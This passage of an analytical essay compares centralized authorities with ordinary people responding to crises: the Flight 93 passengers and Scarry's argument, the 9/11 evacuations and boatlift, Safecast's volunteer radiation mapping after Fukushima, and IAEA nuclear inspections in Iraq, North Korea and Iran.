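Scarry put the Pentagon crash at 9:45, as many newspapers had, though she mentioned the Pentagon's earlier estimate in a note. She also assumed that controllers knew at 8:24 that the hijackers had several planes, because that was when one of them said "We have some planes" over the radio. But the controller couldn't make out the words. A colleague had to replay the tape, and Boston's control centre confirmed the phrase only at 9:05. These corrections shorten most of the warning times in her essay.

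| What someone on the ground could have known | Scarry's warning time before the Pentagon crash | Using the Commission's times |
|---|---|---|
| The hijackers had several planes | 81 minutes | 33 minutes |
| They had crashed one into a building | 58 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Flight 77 had stopped answering its radio | 55 minutes | up to 47 minutes |
| A passenger had reported the hijacking of Flight 77 | 20 minutes | 12 to 22 minutes |

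Her larger mistake was to write as if the military had all this information. Controllers in Boston knew about the tape, those in Indianapolis knew about the missing plane, and the solicitor general knew what his wife had told him but couldn't reach the attorney general. Nobody told the military that hijackers had taken Flight 77. At 9:34, staff at its air defence centre in upstate New York phoned Washington's controllers about a different plane, and a manager there happened to mention that Flight 77 was missing. This is close to Hayek's problem of local knowledge. Useful information was scattered among many people, and the central authorities who were supposed to act on it had no reliable way to get it.

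### What the passengers of Flight 93 found out

Flight 93 had seatback telephones in its coach section, and the hijackers had forced people towards the back of the plane. The National Park Service's *September 11, 2001 Timeline* counts 37 calls, most of them from the last nine rows. The first came at 9:35, when flight attendant Sandy Bradshaw reported the hijacking to a United maintenance office in San Francisco.

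Passengers began calling their families two minutes later. Tom Burnett's wife told him about the planes that had hit the World Trade Center. Jeremy Glick had heard about them from other passengers and asked his wife whether it was true. By 9:49 Linda Gronlund, CeeCee Lyles and Marion Britton had also mentioned the New York crashes in calls or recorded messages. Bradshaw's husband confirmed the news to her at about 9:50.

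The callers got some details wrong. They reported three hijackers when there were four, and Bradshaw thought the plane might be over the Mississippi when it was hundreds of miles further east. They could not tell whether the bomb was real, though it was probably fake, since investigators found no trace of explosives. But they were right about the most important fact, that the hijackers did not intend to land.

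They then planned an attack. Glick told his wife that the passengers were voting on whether to rush the hijackers. Bradshaw was preparing hot water to throw. Todd Beamer told a telephone operator that he and others were planning something. At 9:57, about 20 minutes after the first passenger's call, several people dropped their phones and ran to the front of the plane.

The cockpit recorder captured the fight through the closed door. Ziad Jarrah, the hijacker at the controls, rolled the plane from side to side and then pitched it up and down to throw the passengers off their feet, but they kept attacking. At 10:02 another hijacker shouted to him to pull the plane down, and it hit the ground at 10:03:11. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the hijackers must have thought the passengers were seconds away from breaking into the cockpit, though it did not find that they had done so.

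### What the authorities were doing

Before any plane took off, a computerised screening system had flagged eight of the nineteen hijackers, and an airline agent at Dulles had picked out two more because they seemed suspicious. But the system was meant to stop people from checking in a bomb and then staying off the plane, so security staff mainly took extra care with the men's checked luggage and let all ten board.

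The plan for hijackings failed in a similar way. It assumed that the pilot would report the hijacking, that officials would have time to ask permission up two chains of command, and that a fighter would then follow five miles behind. Boston's controllers ignored the plan and phoned the air defence centre directly at 8:37. That gave the military nine minutes' notice before the first crash, more than it had for any of the other three hijackings.

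The air defence centre did not learn that Flight 93 had been hijacked until 10:07, four minutes after it crashed. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland had asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base. Their superiors at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that runs air traffic control, told them that people higher up had to decide. At 9:49, a manager at the FAA's national command centre asked headquarters about it again and was told that everybody had just left the room. No one at headquarters ever asked the military for fighters.

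Fighters from Langley, Virginia, were already in the air. Air defence staff had sent them up because the FAA had wrongly reported that American 11, which had hit the North Tower, was still flying and on its way to Washington. The fighters then flew east over the ocean because of a mix-up about their flight plan, and were about 150 miles away when Flight 77 hit the Pentagon.

Military commanders later claimed that they would have stopped Flight 93 anyway, but the Commission doubted this. It estimated that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. At about 10:10 the fighter pilots over Washington received an explicit order not to shoot. Vice President Dick Cheney's authorisation to fire reached the air defence centre at 10:31, and officers there didn't pass it on because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it.

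The harm time for the people in Washington was about 45 to 55 minutes from the hijacking. The passengers' response took 35 minutes, and the government's would probably have taken more than an hour.

The authorities did better at clearing the sky. At 9:25 the FAA's command centre stopped all take-offs in the country while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. At 9:42 Ben Sliney, the centre's national operations manager, heard that a plane had hit the Pentagon and ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, an order nobody had ever given before. Controllers brought down about 4,500 aircraft without an accident, and by 12:15 no civilian flights remained over the 48 contiguous states.

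Sliney's order is hard to classify as top-down or bottom-up. He acted on his own initiative, as the passengers did, but his order landed 4,500 planes safely because thousands of controllers and pilots were used to obeying that kind of instruction.

Ed Ballinger, a dispatcher at United, also acted without waiting for orders. At 9:19 he began telling his 16 flights to beware of anyone entering the cockpit. Boston's controllers had asked the FAA's command centre to send a similar warning nationwide, but there is no evidence that it did. Ballinger's message reached Flight 93 at 9:24. The captain, Jason Dahl, was puzzled and asked him to confirm it. The hijackers broke in two minutes later.

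### Scarry's argument

Scarry sees two models of national defence in the two flights. Professionals outside the Pentagon, under central command, tried to protect it and failed, while the people on Flight 93 acted as equals to defend the place where they were, and succeeded. She gives two reasons why the passengers succeeded.

One advantage for the people on board was that they could see the hijackers, count them and watch where they stood, whereas a fighter pilot had to work out from radio silence and missing radar signals which plane was in trouble.

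They also had independent sources of information outside the plane, and they checked what they heard with several people they trusted instead of relying on a single authority. Scarry divides what they did into eight steps: they located the hijackers, heard about the World Trade Center, verified the news, consulted one another and their families, voted, prepared themselves for death, said goodbye and acted. She compares the plane to a small legislative assembly or a town meeting.

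Scarry's other reason is consent. A fighter pilot who shoots down an airliner kills fellow citizens who have had no say, whereas the passengers on Flight 93 voted before risking their own lives. She thinks nobody else could legitimately have made that choice for them.

She then applies this to war in general, arguing that for fifty years American presidents have bypassed Congress on the grounds that modern weapons leave no time for debate. Yet on 11 September the centralised military was too slow, while a group of passengers who were strangers to each other debated, voted and acted in about 23 minutes. She concludes that the country should return to the distributed defence its constitution intended, in which Congress debates and declares war. In the long run, she says, it should give up nuclear weapons, which a president can use without asking anyone, even if that means bringing back the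 draft.

Her more modest practical advice is to make phone calls between planes and the ground as easy as possible. She objects to a proposal that would have let officials take over mobile networks in an emergency. She accepts locked cockpit doors and armed marshals because both work from inside the plane.

The comparison between the flights largely holds with the correct times. The passengers began their assault about 29 minutes after the hijacking, or 20 after the first passenger's call, which is close to her figure. Her point about information is also good, though the sources were less independent than she suggests, because most of the people on the ground had probably learned about the towers from the same television coverage. The passengers' advantage was that they could talk to several people who had no reason to lie to them and whom the hijackers couldn't impersonate. The air defence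 centre, by contrast, relied on one chain of officials and sent its fighters after a plane that had already crashed.

The inference from airliners to nuclear weapons is much weaker. The air defence system was built to watch for attacks from abroad, and its commanders had not planned for airliners hijacked inside the country, so its failure that morning is little evidence of how fast it could have detected a missile. A missile also has no passengers, so the passengers' revolt on Flight 93 does not suggest another way of stopping one.

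### The replies

The *Boston Review* printed several responses, and the debate became Scarry's book *Who Defended the Country*, with nine respondents. In the best reply, the defence analyst Charles Knight pointed out that if the plane was the ground to be defended, the defence failed, because the plane crashed and everyone aboard died. If the ground was Washington, the passengers defended it from outside, just as a fighter jet would have. Scarry can count Flight 93 as a success for defence from inside only by switching between these two meanings of "ground".

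This seems right, and it leaves consent as her stronger argument. But the evidence for consent is also thin. Only one caller is known to have described a vote, and nobody knows how many people took part or whether anyone voted against. People on the ground had no vote. The plane crashed three miles from Shanksville, a town of 245 people, where the roughly 490 pupils at the school felt the building shake.

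Knight also argued that the main problem that day was surprise rather than speed. The country guarded its bombers closely, but officials had not understood that a full airliner could do as much damage as a squadron of them. The case of the flagged hijackers supports his argument, because the authorities had time to stop those men but no reason to. He was wrong to leave open the possibility that a fighter had shot down Flight 93. The Commission later showed that the military didn't know about the hijacking in time to do so.

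Kahn objected in *Democracy Won't Help* that it is hard to generalise from Flight 93. Nobody had a chance to deliberate when Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, or when someone sent anthrax through the post in 2001. Terrorists can choose methods that don't give a group of angry people time to react. He also saw a danger of mob action against passengers who looked Middle Eastern, a risk Scarry doesn't discuss.

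Kahn's examples show the limits of Scarry's argument better than anything else in the debate. The passengers needed an enemy they could see, half an hour, a telephone and some physical action they could take. Even a respondent who sided with Scarry in the Boston Review, and wanted public debate before a war with Iraq, thought that "public participation is not possible or appropriate" in the conduct of such a war.

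### What Flight 93 owed to luck and to the other flights

The passengers on Flight 93 could learn what the hijackers intended because people had already died in the earlier attacks and because their own plane took off late. Planes at Newark usually took off about 15 minutes after leaving the gate, and the other three teams of hijackers attacked within 30 minutes of take-off. If Flight 93 had followed this pattern, the hijackers would have seized it by about 8:45, before any plane had hit a building. The passengers might still have heard the news by phone, but they would have had less time to act on it. The hijackers actually attacked at 9:28, 25 minutes after the second tower was hit, when television viewers had long understood that the crashes were deliberate.

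An immigration inspector probably helped to thwart the Flight 93 hijackers too. Flight 93 had four hijackers, while the other planes had five each. The likely fifth man had flown to Orlando in August, but the inspector was suspicious and refused to let him into the country.

Outside information may not have been essential, though. On United 175, the second plane to hit the towers, the passenger Brian Sweeney told his mother at about 8:59 that people were thinking of storming the cockpit. A minute later another passenger, Peter Hanson, guessed that the hijackers meant to fly into a building. The passengers seem to have understood the danger without knowing about the first crash, but they were still talking about storming the cockpit when the plane hit the South Tower at 9:03, at most 21 minutes after it was hijacked.

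The idea of fighting back spread quickly to other air travelers without any agency having to recommend it. Before September 2001, crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers, who usually wanted to land somewhere and negotiate. A letter in The New Republic's *Correspondence*, apparently from a pilot, predicted that the next person to pull a knife on a plane would "get pummeled to death by the passengers".

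On 22 December 2001 Richard Reid tried to light explosives in his shoe on an American Airlines flight from Paris to Miami with 197 people aboard. Passengers and crew held him down and tied him up with belts and headphone wires, and two doctors on board sedated him. Fighter jets escorted the plane to Boston, but by then the danger was over. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb in his underwear on a flight approaching Detroit. A passenger, Jasper Schuringa, climbed over the seats to reach him, and the crew put out the fire.

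Authorities had noticed both men. French police questioned Reid the day before his attack, which made him miss his flight, but let him travel the next day. Abdulmutallab's father warned the American embassy in Nigeria about a month before the attack, but officials didn't put his son on the no-fly list. In both cases, the people on board made up for the authorities' failure.

They were also lucky that neither bomb went off properly. If either had, the passengers could have done nothing. Both men had chosen a method that didn't require control of the plane, which made the passengers' new readiness to fight much less useful.

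### Cockpit doors

In 2001, FAA rules already required pilots to keep the cockpit door locked, but the doors were flimsy. The agency ordered airlines to install doors that could withstand a determined attacker and small-arms fire, with a deadline of April 2003. This was ordinary top-down governance, and the new doors could stop a hijacker before a struggle began, which passengers couldn't do.

In *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller tried to estimate how much each layer of security reduces the risk of an attack. They assumed that without the new measures, an attack like that of 2001 would happen once every ten years, causing an average of about 300 deaths a year. They credited half of the reduction in risk to better intelligence, policing and airport screening. They split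 the other half equally between stronger cockpit doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals, about 16.7 per cent each. Because marshals flew on only about one flight in ten, Stewart and Mueller cut the marshals' share to 1.67 per cent.

| Measure | Assumed cut in risk | Lives saved a year | Cost a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger cockpit doors | 16.67% | 50 | $40 million | $0.8 million |
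| Air marshals | 1.67% | 5 | $900 million | $180 million |

American agencies usually accept a safety rule if it costs less than several million dollars per life saved. The doors cost far less than that, and the marshals cost far more. Passenger resistance costs the government almost nothing and is assumed to contribute as much as the doors, but nobody has measured how many hijackings either has deterred, so the figures can't show which matters more. The gap between the doors and the marshals is more convincing, because it would remain even if the assumptions changed quite a lot. Knight had called for well-trained marshals on every flight, which would have been far more expensive still.

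The two cheap measures also make each other more effective. A strong door gives passengers time to reach an attacker, and the passengers keep him from working on the door undisturbed.

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain left the cockpit, then locked him out and set the plane to descend. The captain could normally have opened the door with an emergency code, but Lubitz could override it with a switch inside the cockpit, which the designers had included in case a hijacker forced the crew to reveal the code. The captain knocked, called out and finally tried to break the door down. About ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

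People outside the cockpit had noticed the danger in time to act, but the safety measure stopped them. Doctors had also seen signs of trouble, and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for Lubitz two weeks before the crash. Nobody told the airline, and German privacy law made it risky for doctors to do so. European regulators responded by recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, as American airlines already required, but relaxed the recommendation the following year.

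The Germanwings crash shows what can go wrong when a rule made for one kind of attacker leaves everyone else without a way to intervene. But the doors weren't necessarily a mistake. On Stewart and Mueller's assumptions, stronger doors in the United States save as many lives in three years as were lost on the Germanwings flight.

### The towers and the harbour

People in New York also had to choose between official instructions and their own judgement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal research agency, interviewed more than 1,000 survivors for a 2005 study of the evacuation. It estimated that about 17,400 people were in the two towers when the first plane hit. Around 87 per cent of them got out, including 99 per cent of those below the floors the planes struck.

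The South Tower is the more informative case because its occupants had 16 minutes between the two crashes. Many started to leave immediately. At about 9:00 building staff announced that the tower was secure and that people could return to their offices. Two minutes later they announced that people could leave if conditions on their floor warranted it, and at 9:03 the second plane hit. The study estimated that about 3,000 people survived because they had started down on their own and the lifts were still working.

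Emergency telephone operators told callers in both towers to stay where they were and wait for firefighters. This advice is sensible in an ordinary high-rise fire, which usually affects only a few floors. Fire chiefs at the scene had decided within about ten minutes of the first crash to empty both buildings, but no one told the operators. In the North Tower the advice made no difference to people above the impact, because the plane had cut every staircase. In the South Tower one staircase remained passable, and only 18 people from the impact floors or above used it to escape. Neither the operators nor most of the callers knew about it.

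But the building's owners had also made it easier to leave early. After a bomb in the basement forced an evacuation in 1993 that took more than four hours, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey added emergency lighting and glowing paint in the stairwells and ran regular fire drills. The towers were also less than half full that morning. The federal study estimated that about 14,000 people would have died if they had been full, because the stairs couldn't have carried everyone down in time. People's readiness to leave wouldn't have solved that problem, because builders and building codes determine how wide the stairs are.

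Outside, hundreds of thousands of people were stranded at the southern tip of Manhattan because the subway had stopped and many bridges and tunnels were closed. The disaster researchers James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who also wrote about creativity in the emergency response in *Beyond September 11th* (Natural Hazards Research and Applications Information Center, 2003), studied the evacuation by boat. Ferries, tugs, dinner-cruise boats and private craft carried between 300,000 and 500,000 people across the water that day. There was no plan for evacuating Manhattan by water. Captains saw the smoke and the crowds on the sea wall, and many headed over before anyone asked them to.

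The Coast Guard joined in rather than taking over. Later in the morning its officers radioed for all available boats, and some officers directed traffic and assigned landing places from a harbour pilots' vessel. The Coast Guard let captains carry more passengers than the rules allowed. Crews hung up bedsheets painted with destinations so that people knew which queue to join.

In *American Dunkirk* (2016), Kendra and Wachtendorf attribute the evacuation's success mainly to what the participants already shared. The captains knew the currents, the piers and one another, and many had worked with the Coast Guard for years. The evacuation therefore looks more like the fisheries Elinor Ostrom studied than like cooperation among strangers. The captains also already had the boats that the crowd needed.

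## Nuclear technology: volunteer radiation maps and treaty inspections

People living near a damaged reactor cannot see radiation the way the boat captains in New York harbour could see who needed help, so they need a detector or someone they trust who has one. Volunteers with home-made detectors took useful measurements after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Nuclear technology also creates a second hazard, the material for bombs, which a government can hide in a tunnel. Treaty inspectors do most of the monitoring for this material, though outsiders have caught some things the inspectors missed.

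### What Japan's government knew

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan had a computer system for such emergencies, SPEEDI (the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information), which forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material. To predict doses, its operators needed to know how much was escaping, but the plant's sensors had lost power too. They entered a nominal release instead, so the forecasts showed the direction of the fallout but not its strength.

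The government told everyone within 3, then 10, then 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. Thousands of people from the town of Namie went to a district north-west of the plant and stayed for three nights. On 15 March wind and rain brought the heaviest fallout in that direction. A government panel later found that the SPEEDI forecasts could have prevented such mistakes, according to *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*.

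| Date | Authorities | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2011 | SPEEDI begins hourly forecasts | |
| 12 March | Government orders evacuation within 20 km | |
| 15 March | Officials decide to withhold the forecasts | |
| About 18 March | | A website begins collecting readings |
| 22 March | United States publishes an aerial survey | |
| 23 March | Japan publishes its first SPEEDI map | |
| 11 April | Government announces evacuation of areas further north-west | |
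| Late April | Japan releases the hourly forecasts | |
| May | | Safecast has a handful of its own readings online |
| 2013 | | About 10 million readings |
| 2016 | | 50 million readings |

According to an internal document described by The Japan Times (2012), the science minister and senior officials agreed on 15 March that the forecasts, one of which assumed that the reactors would lose everything in their cores, "could by no means be released to the public". Although the ministry withheld the forecasts from residents, it used them that same day to choose where to send a monitoring team. The team measured 330 microsieverts an hour north-west of the plant. Someone outdoors there would have reached the normal annual limit for the public, 1,000 microsieverts, in about three hours.

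Officials gave several reasons. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister who later became nuclear disaster minister, called the data incomplete and inaccurate. In an interview that Bellona (2011) reposted, he said he first saw them on 23 March and published them that day. The head of the Nuclear Safety Commission admitted that he had hesitated because an announcement "would cause social turmoil", according to a newspaper report quoted in *What Did They Know...?*. A senior official in charge of running SPEEDI said the government should have used it to set the evacuation zones, 6abc reported.

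Several official inquiries concluded that the government should have used the forecasts, but parliament's own commission thought them of limited value for planning an evacuation. The commission's view was reasonable for the first days, because a forecast made without knowing when a release will happen changes direction whenever the wind does. But that uncertainty didn't justify staying silent once a team had measured the fallout on the ground.

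American aircraft surveyed the area from 17 to 19 March, and Washington passed the results to Japan, whose ministries neither published them nor used them for the evacuation. The US Department of Energy put its map online on 22 March, the day before Japan released anything from SPEEDI. Japanese officials had noticed the danger first, but the US government was the first to publish a good map of it. Japanese authorities had the information within days but did not release it, so the slowness Garreau criticizes in authorities was, in this case, in sharing information.

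### Building the volunteer map

Volunteers in Japan and the United States started a website, RDTN.org, about a week after the accident and soon renamed the project Safecast. Creative Commons' *Safecast* describes a fundraising campaign for a single feed that would combine government, private and amateur readings. But there were few official readings. Makery's *Safecast's DIY Geiger counter for Fukushima* (2014) explains that much of the data already online was under copyright or came from instruments whose readings nobody could compare. The group lent its few Geiger counters to people travelling to Fukushima and asked them to photograph the display with a phone, which recorded the location.

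The volunteers then fixed a home-made counter to the side of a car. The Japan Times (2018) reported that radiation levels differed sharply from street to street, while the government was issuing averages for whole cities. A city average is little use to a family deciding whether a child can play in the garden. PRI (2013) followed Joe Moross, a volunteer who chose roads he hadn't driven before so that people could find the reading in front of their own house.

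Safecast's standard detector, the bGeigie, combines a Geiger tube, a GPS receiver and a memory card, and it logs a reading every five seconds. Volunteers can build one from a kit. To convert counts into a dose rate, the group calibrates the device for caesium-137, the isotope that matters most around Fukushima in the long run. For the usual tube, 334 counts a minute equal one microsievert an hour. The conversion is less accurate for other isotopes because a Geiger tube counts particles without measuring their energy. Moderators check each uploaded log before adding it to the map, and anyone may reuse the data.

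The collection reached 10 million readings after two years, according to the Institute for the Future, and 50 million after five, according to Hearn (2016) in *Crowdsourcing the environment of Fukushima and beyond*. These totals sound more impressive than they are, because a car taking a reading every five seconds produces 720 an hour wherever it drives. At that rate, 50 million readings take about 69,000 hours, which is still a lot of unpaid driving.

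Two published studies found that Safecast volunteers' readings broadly agreed with official measurements. Mark Coletti and colleagues (2017) compared the readings with the American aerial survey of Fukushima Prefecture, and Carolynne Hultquist and Guido Cervone (2018) made a similar comparison with official data. Exact agreement with the aerial survey would be suspicious, because an aircraft averages over several hundred metres of ground, while a car measures one strip of road, which rain may have washed cleaner than the fields beside it.

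Sean Bonner, one of the founders, claims more than this. He told the Institute for the Future that evacuation centres were obviously in the wrong neighbourhoods, and that the government confirmed Safecast's findings and changed its evacuation routes. The dates make it doubtful that Safecast changed the main evacuation. The government announced the extension to the north-west on 11 April 2011, and PRI reports that the group had posted only a handful of measurements in May 2011. Safecast may have influenced smaller decisions later.

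### Limits of the map

The map came too late to prevent some of the harm. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer there, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than 2 per cent of what fell on 15 March remained by 1 May. To protect themselves, people had to stay indoors, leave, take iodine tablets or stop drinking local milk within days, and only the authorities had forecasts that early. But caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so a map that took two years to fill in could still help people decide where to live, farm or walk the dog.

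The volunteers also could not fix the accident itself. Plant workers, soldiers and firefighters pumped water into the reactors and fuel pools. The government ordered evacuations, provided buses and shelters, restricted the sale of food and decided how much radiation people had to accept. Safecast could publish radiation readings, but it had no authority to order measures such as closing a school.

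Citizens could put pressure on the officials who set radiation limits. On 19 April the science ministry allowed Fukushima's schools to use their playgrounds at radiation levels that could add up to 20,000 microsieverts a year, twenty times the normal public limit. Parents protested, and one of the prime minister's scientific advisers resigned. On 27 May the ministry adopted a target of 1,000 microsieverts a year at school and offered to help pay for removing contaminated soil. Safecast stayed out of such arguments. *Safecast or the Production of Collective Intelligence on Radiation Risks after 3.11* describes its members' claim that their data are "politically neutral". Staying out probably helped people on both sides trust the readings, but it left others to argue about what level was safe.

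It is hard to say how much the government's silence or the volunteers' work affected rates of illness. The UN's scientific committee on radiation reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. But Fukushima Prefecture counts more than 2,300 deaths from the strain of evacuation and other after-effects of the disaster, many of them among old people. A street-by-street map can therefore protect people by showing where they don't need to leave. Safecast member Azby Brown says in his slides, *Safecast* (Brown, 2016), that people had to decide quickly whether to flee, and that social media made the situation look worse than did the official sources they no longer trusted.

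### Why inspectors can count bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosion, and bomb-makers usually want about 90 per cent. Reaching that level takes a large plant, such as one with thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor, and extracting it from the used fuel takes a heavily shielded factory. Few companies make the specialised equipment, and the main exporting countries share lists of items they will sell only under inspection.

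This scarcity is what makes central control possible. Anyone with a press could reprint Luther's pamphlets, but nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium. (Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines that bombs need no such material, and people who want to control synthetic DNA hope to find a comparable bottleneck in biology.)

Volunteers with Geiger counters couldn't do this job. Highly enriched uranium gives off so little penetrating radiation that a modest layer of lead hides it, and it is kept where the public can't get close. Volunteers help most when a hazard is spread over a whole province and anyone can measure it, while inspectors, if a treaty gives them access, help most with rare, dangerous material that is locked away but can be weighed.

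The treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check all their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has and where. The operator of every plant then keeps accounts much as a warehouse does:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

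If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 100 and ships 80, it should have 520 left. If inspectors find 518, they want to know what happened to the other two kilograms. They weigh containers, take samples, seal doors and leave cameras running between visits. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a plant could deceive inspectors, such as installing dummy fuel or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

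The agency sets its targets in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is more than the physical minimum, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The glossary also estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The timeliness goals determine how often inspectors check.

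| Material | One significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Uranium containing 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

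A study of timely detection by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes a rule that the time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The first two rows fall short of this rule, because a state with metal ready could finish its bomb parts well before a monthly inspection. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, so the gap is smaller in practice for most countries. Even a perfect inspection can only alert other governments, which still have to act. According to the glossary, inspections also work partly by deterrence, because a state that expects to be caught may not try, but nobody can really measure this effect.

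Accounting also gets harder as plants get bigger. If a factory handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error can reach 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. By 1994 a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai could not account for about 70 kilograms of plutonium, most of which turned out to be stuck inside the equipment.

### Iraq and North Korea

Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place, but they missed a bomb programme. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings there that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a rush project to make a bomb from the safeguarded fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors uncovered most of the programme only after Iraq's defeat, when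 the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers, and defectors and intelligence agencies told them where to look.

The IAEA responded by trying to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It started a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its members agreed a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States can decline to sign it.

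South Africa was an easier case, largely because it wanted the inspectors to succeed. It joined the treaty in 1991 and announced two years later that it had secretly built six bombs and taken them apart. Inspectors went through its old production records and found the amount of uranium broadly consistent with its account.

In North Korea, the inspectors noticed the problem early. The country told them in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, about 90 grams, but their samples showed that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared waste sites, but North Korea refused to let the inspectors in and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

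Inspectors took the first suspicious samples fourteen years before the test, so the warning came early enough. But they had no way to make North Korea comply, and the governments that might have forced it to comply couldn't find a remedy they were willing to keep up for long enough. More people detecting the plutonium would not have changed this.

### Exiles and satellite images

Outsiders had their best-known success in Iran. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which it described as a fuel-production plant. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a small private think tank, published commercial satellite images and identified the site as a probable centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003.

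Western intelligence agencies probably already knew about Natanz, and one of them may have given the exiles the information, so this was less of a grassroots discovery than it looks. But publicity put pressure on Iran that secret knowledge had not. Iran temporarily suspended enrichment, and a 2015 agreement limited it until the United States withdrew in 2018.

Iran argued that it had broken no rule by building Natanz quietly. The original rule required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version that requires a report as soon as a state decides to build. Iran stopped applying that version in 2021, but the IAEA maintains that it cannot do so on its own.

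The exiles' later record shows why someone needs to check tips like this one. In 2015 the same group announced another secret enrichment site, near Tehran, and offered a photograph of a heavy steel door as evidence. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher in California, and other amateur and professional analysts traced the photograph to the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. These analysts, outsiders like the exiles, corrected the group within days, without waiting for an inspection.

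Until about 2000, only governments had satellite pictures good enough for this work. Independent analysts now buy them from private companies and use them to study countries where inspectors have few rights. In 2021, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies found 119 apparent missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and no inspector had the right to look for its silos.

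Overhead photographs don't show what is inside a building, however. In 2010 North Korea invited the American scientist Siegfried Hecker into a building at its Yongbyon nuclear complex and showed him what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. Analysts had been photographing the complex for years without knowing the centrifuges were there. Outside analysts also get their images from companies that need government licences, so a government may be able to restrict the images when they matter most.

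### Iran since June 2025

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined in on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

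The agency then lost track of the uranium. It estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a fairly short technical step from bomb grade. At 60 per cent, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records a letter of 30 July reminding Iran that such material needs checking every month. Iran agreed to procedures for new inspections in September and allowed about a dozen by mid-November, none of them at the bombed sites. On 20 November the board demanded more information, and Iran declared the September agreement over.

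A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reports a visit to the Bushehr power plant at the start of that month. The agency received no access to or information about any other declared facility during the reporting period. It could not give the amount, composition or location of the enriched uranium.

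Little had changed by November. The agency told its members that it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Bushehr was still the only site the agency had inspected in the previous quarter. The agency has not found that Iran moved the uranium into a weapons programme, but it can't rule that out, and after 17 months a monthly check is long overdue.

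Commercial satellites have filled only a little of the gap. In early 2026 the agency saw regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and activity at the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow. But without access to Natanz and Fordow, it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities" there, according to its February report, which is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Independent analysts looking at similar images have the same problem.

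The board's rules oblige it to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it repeatedly delayed doing so to give Iran another chance, as the UK government (2026) acknowledged. It voted for a referral in September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China, which can both veto action in the Council, voted against.

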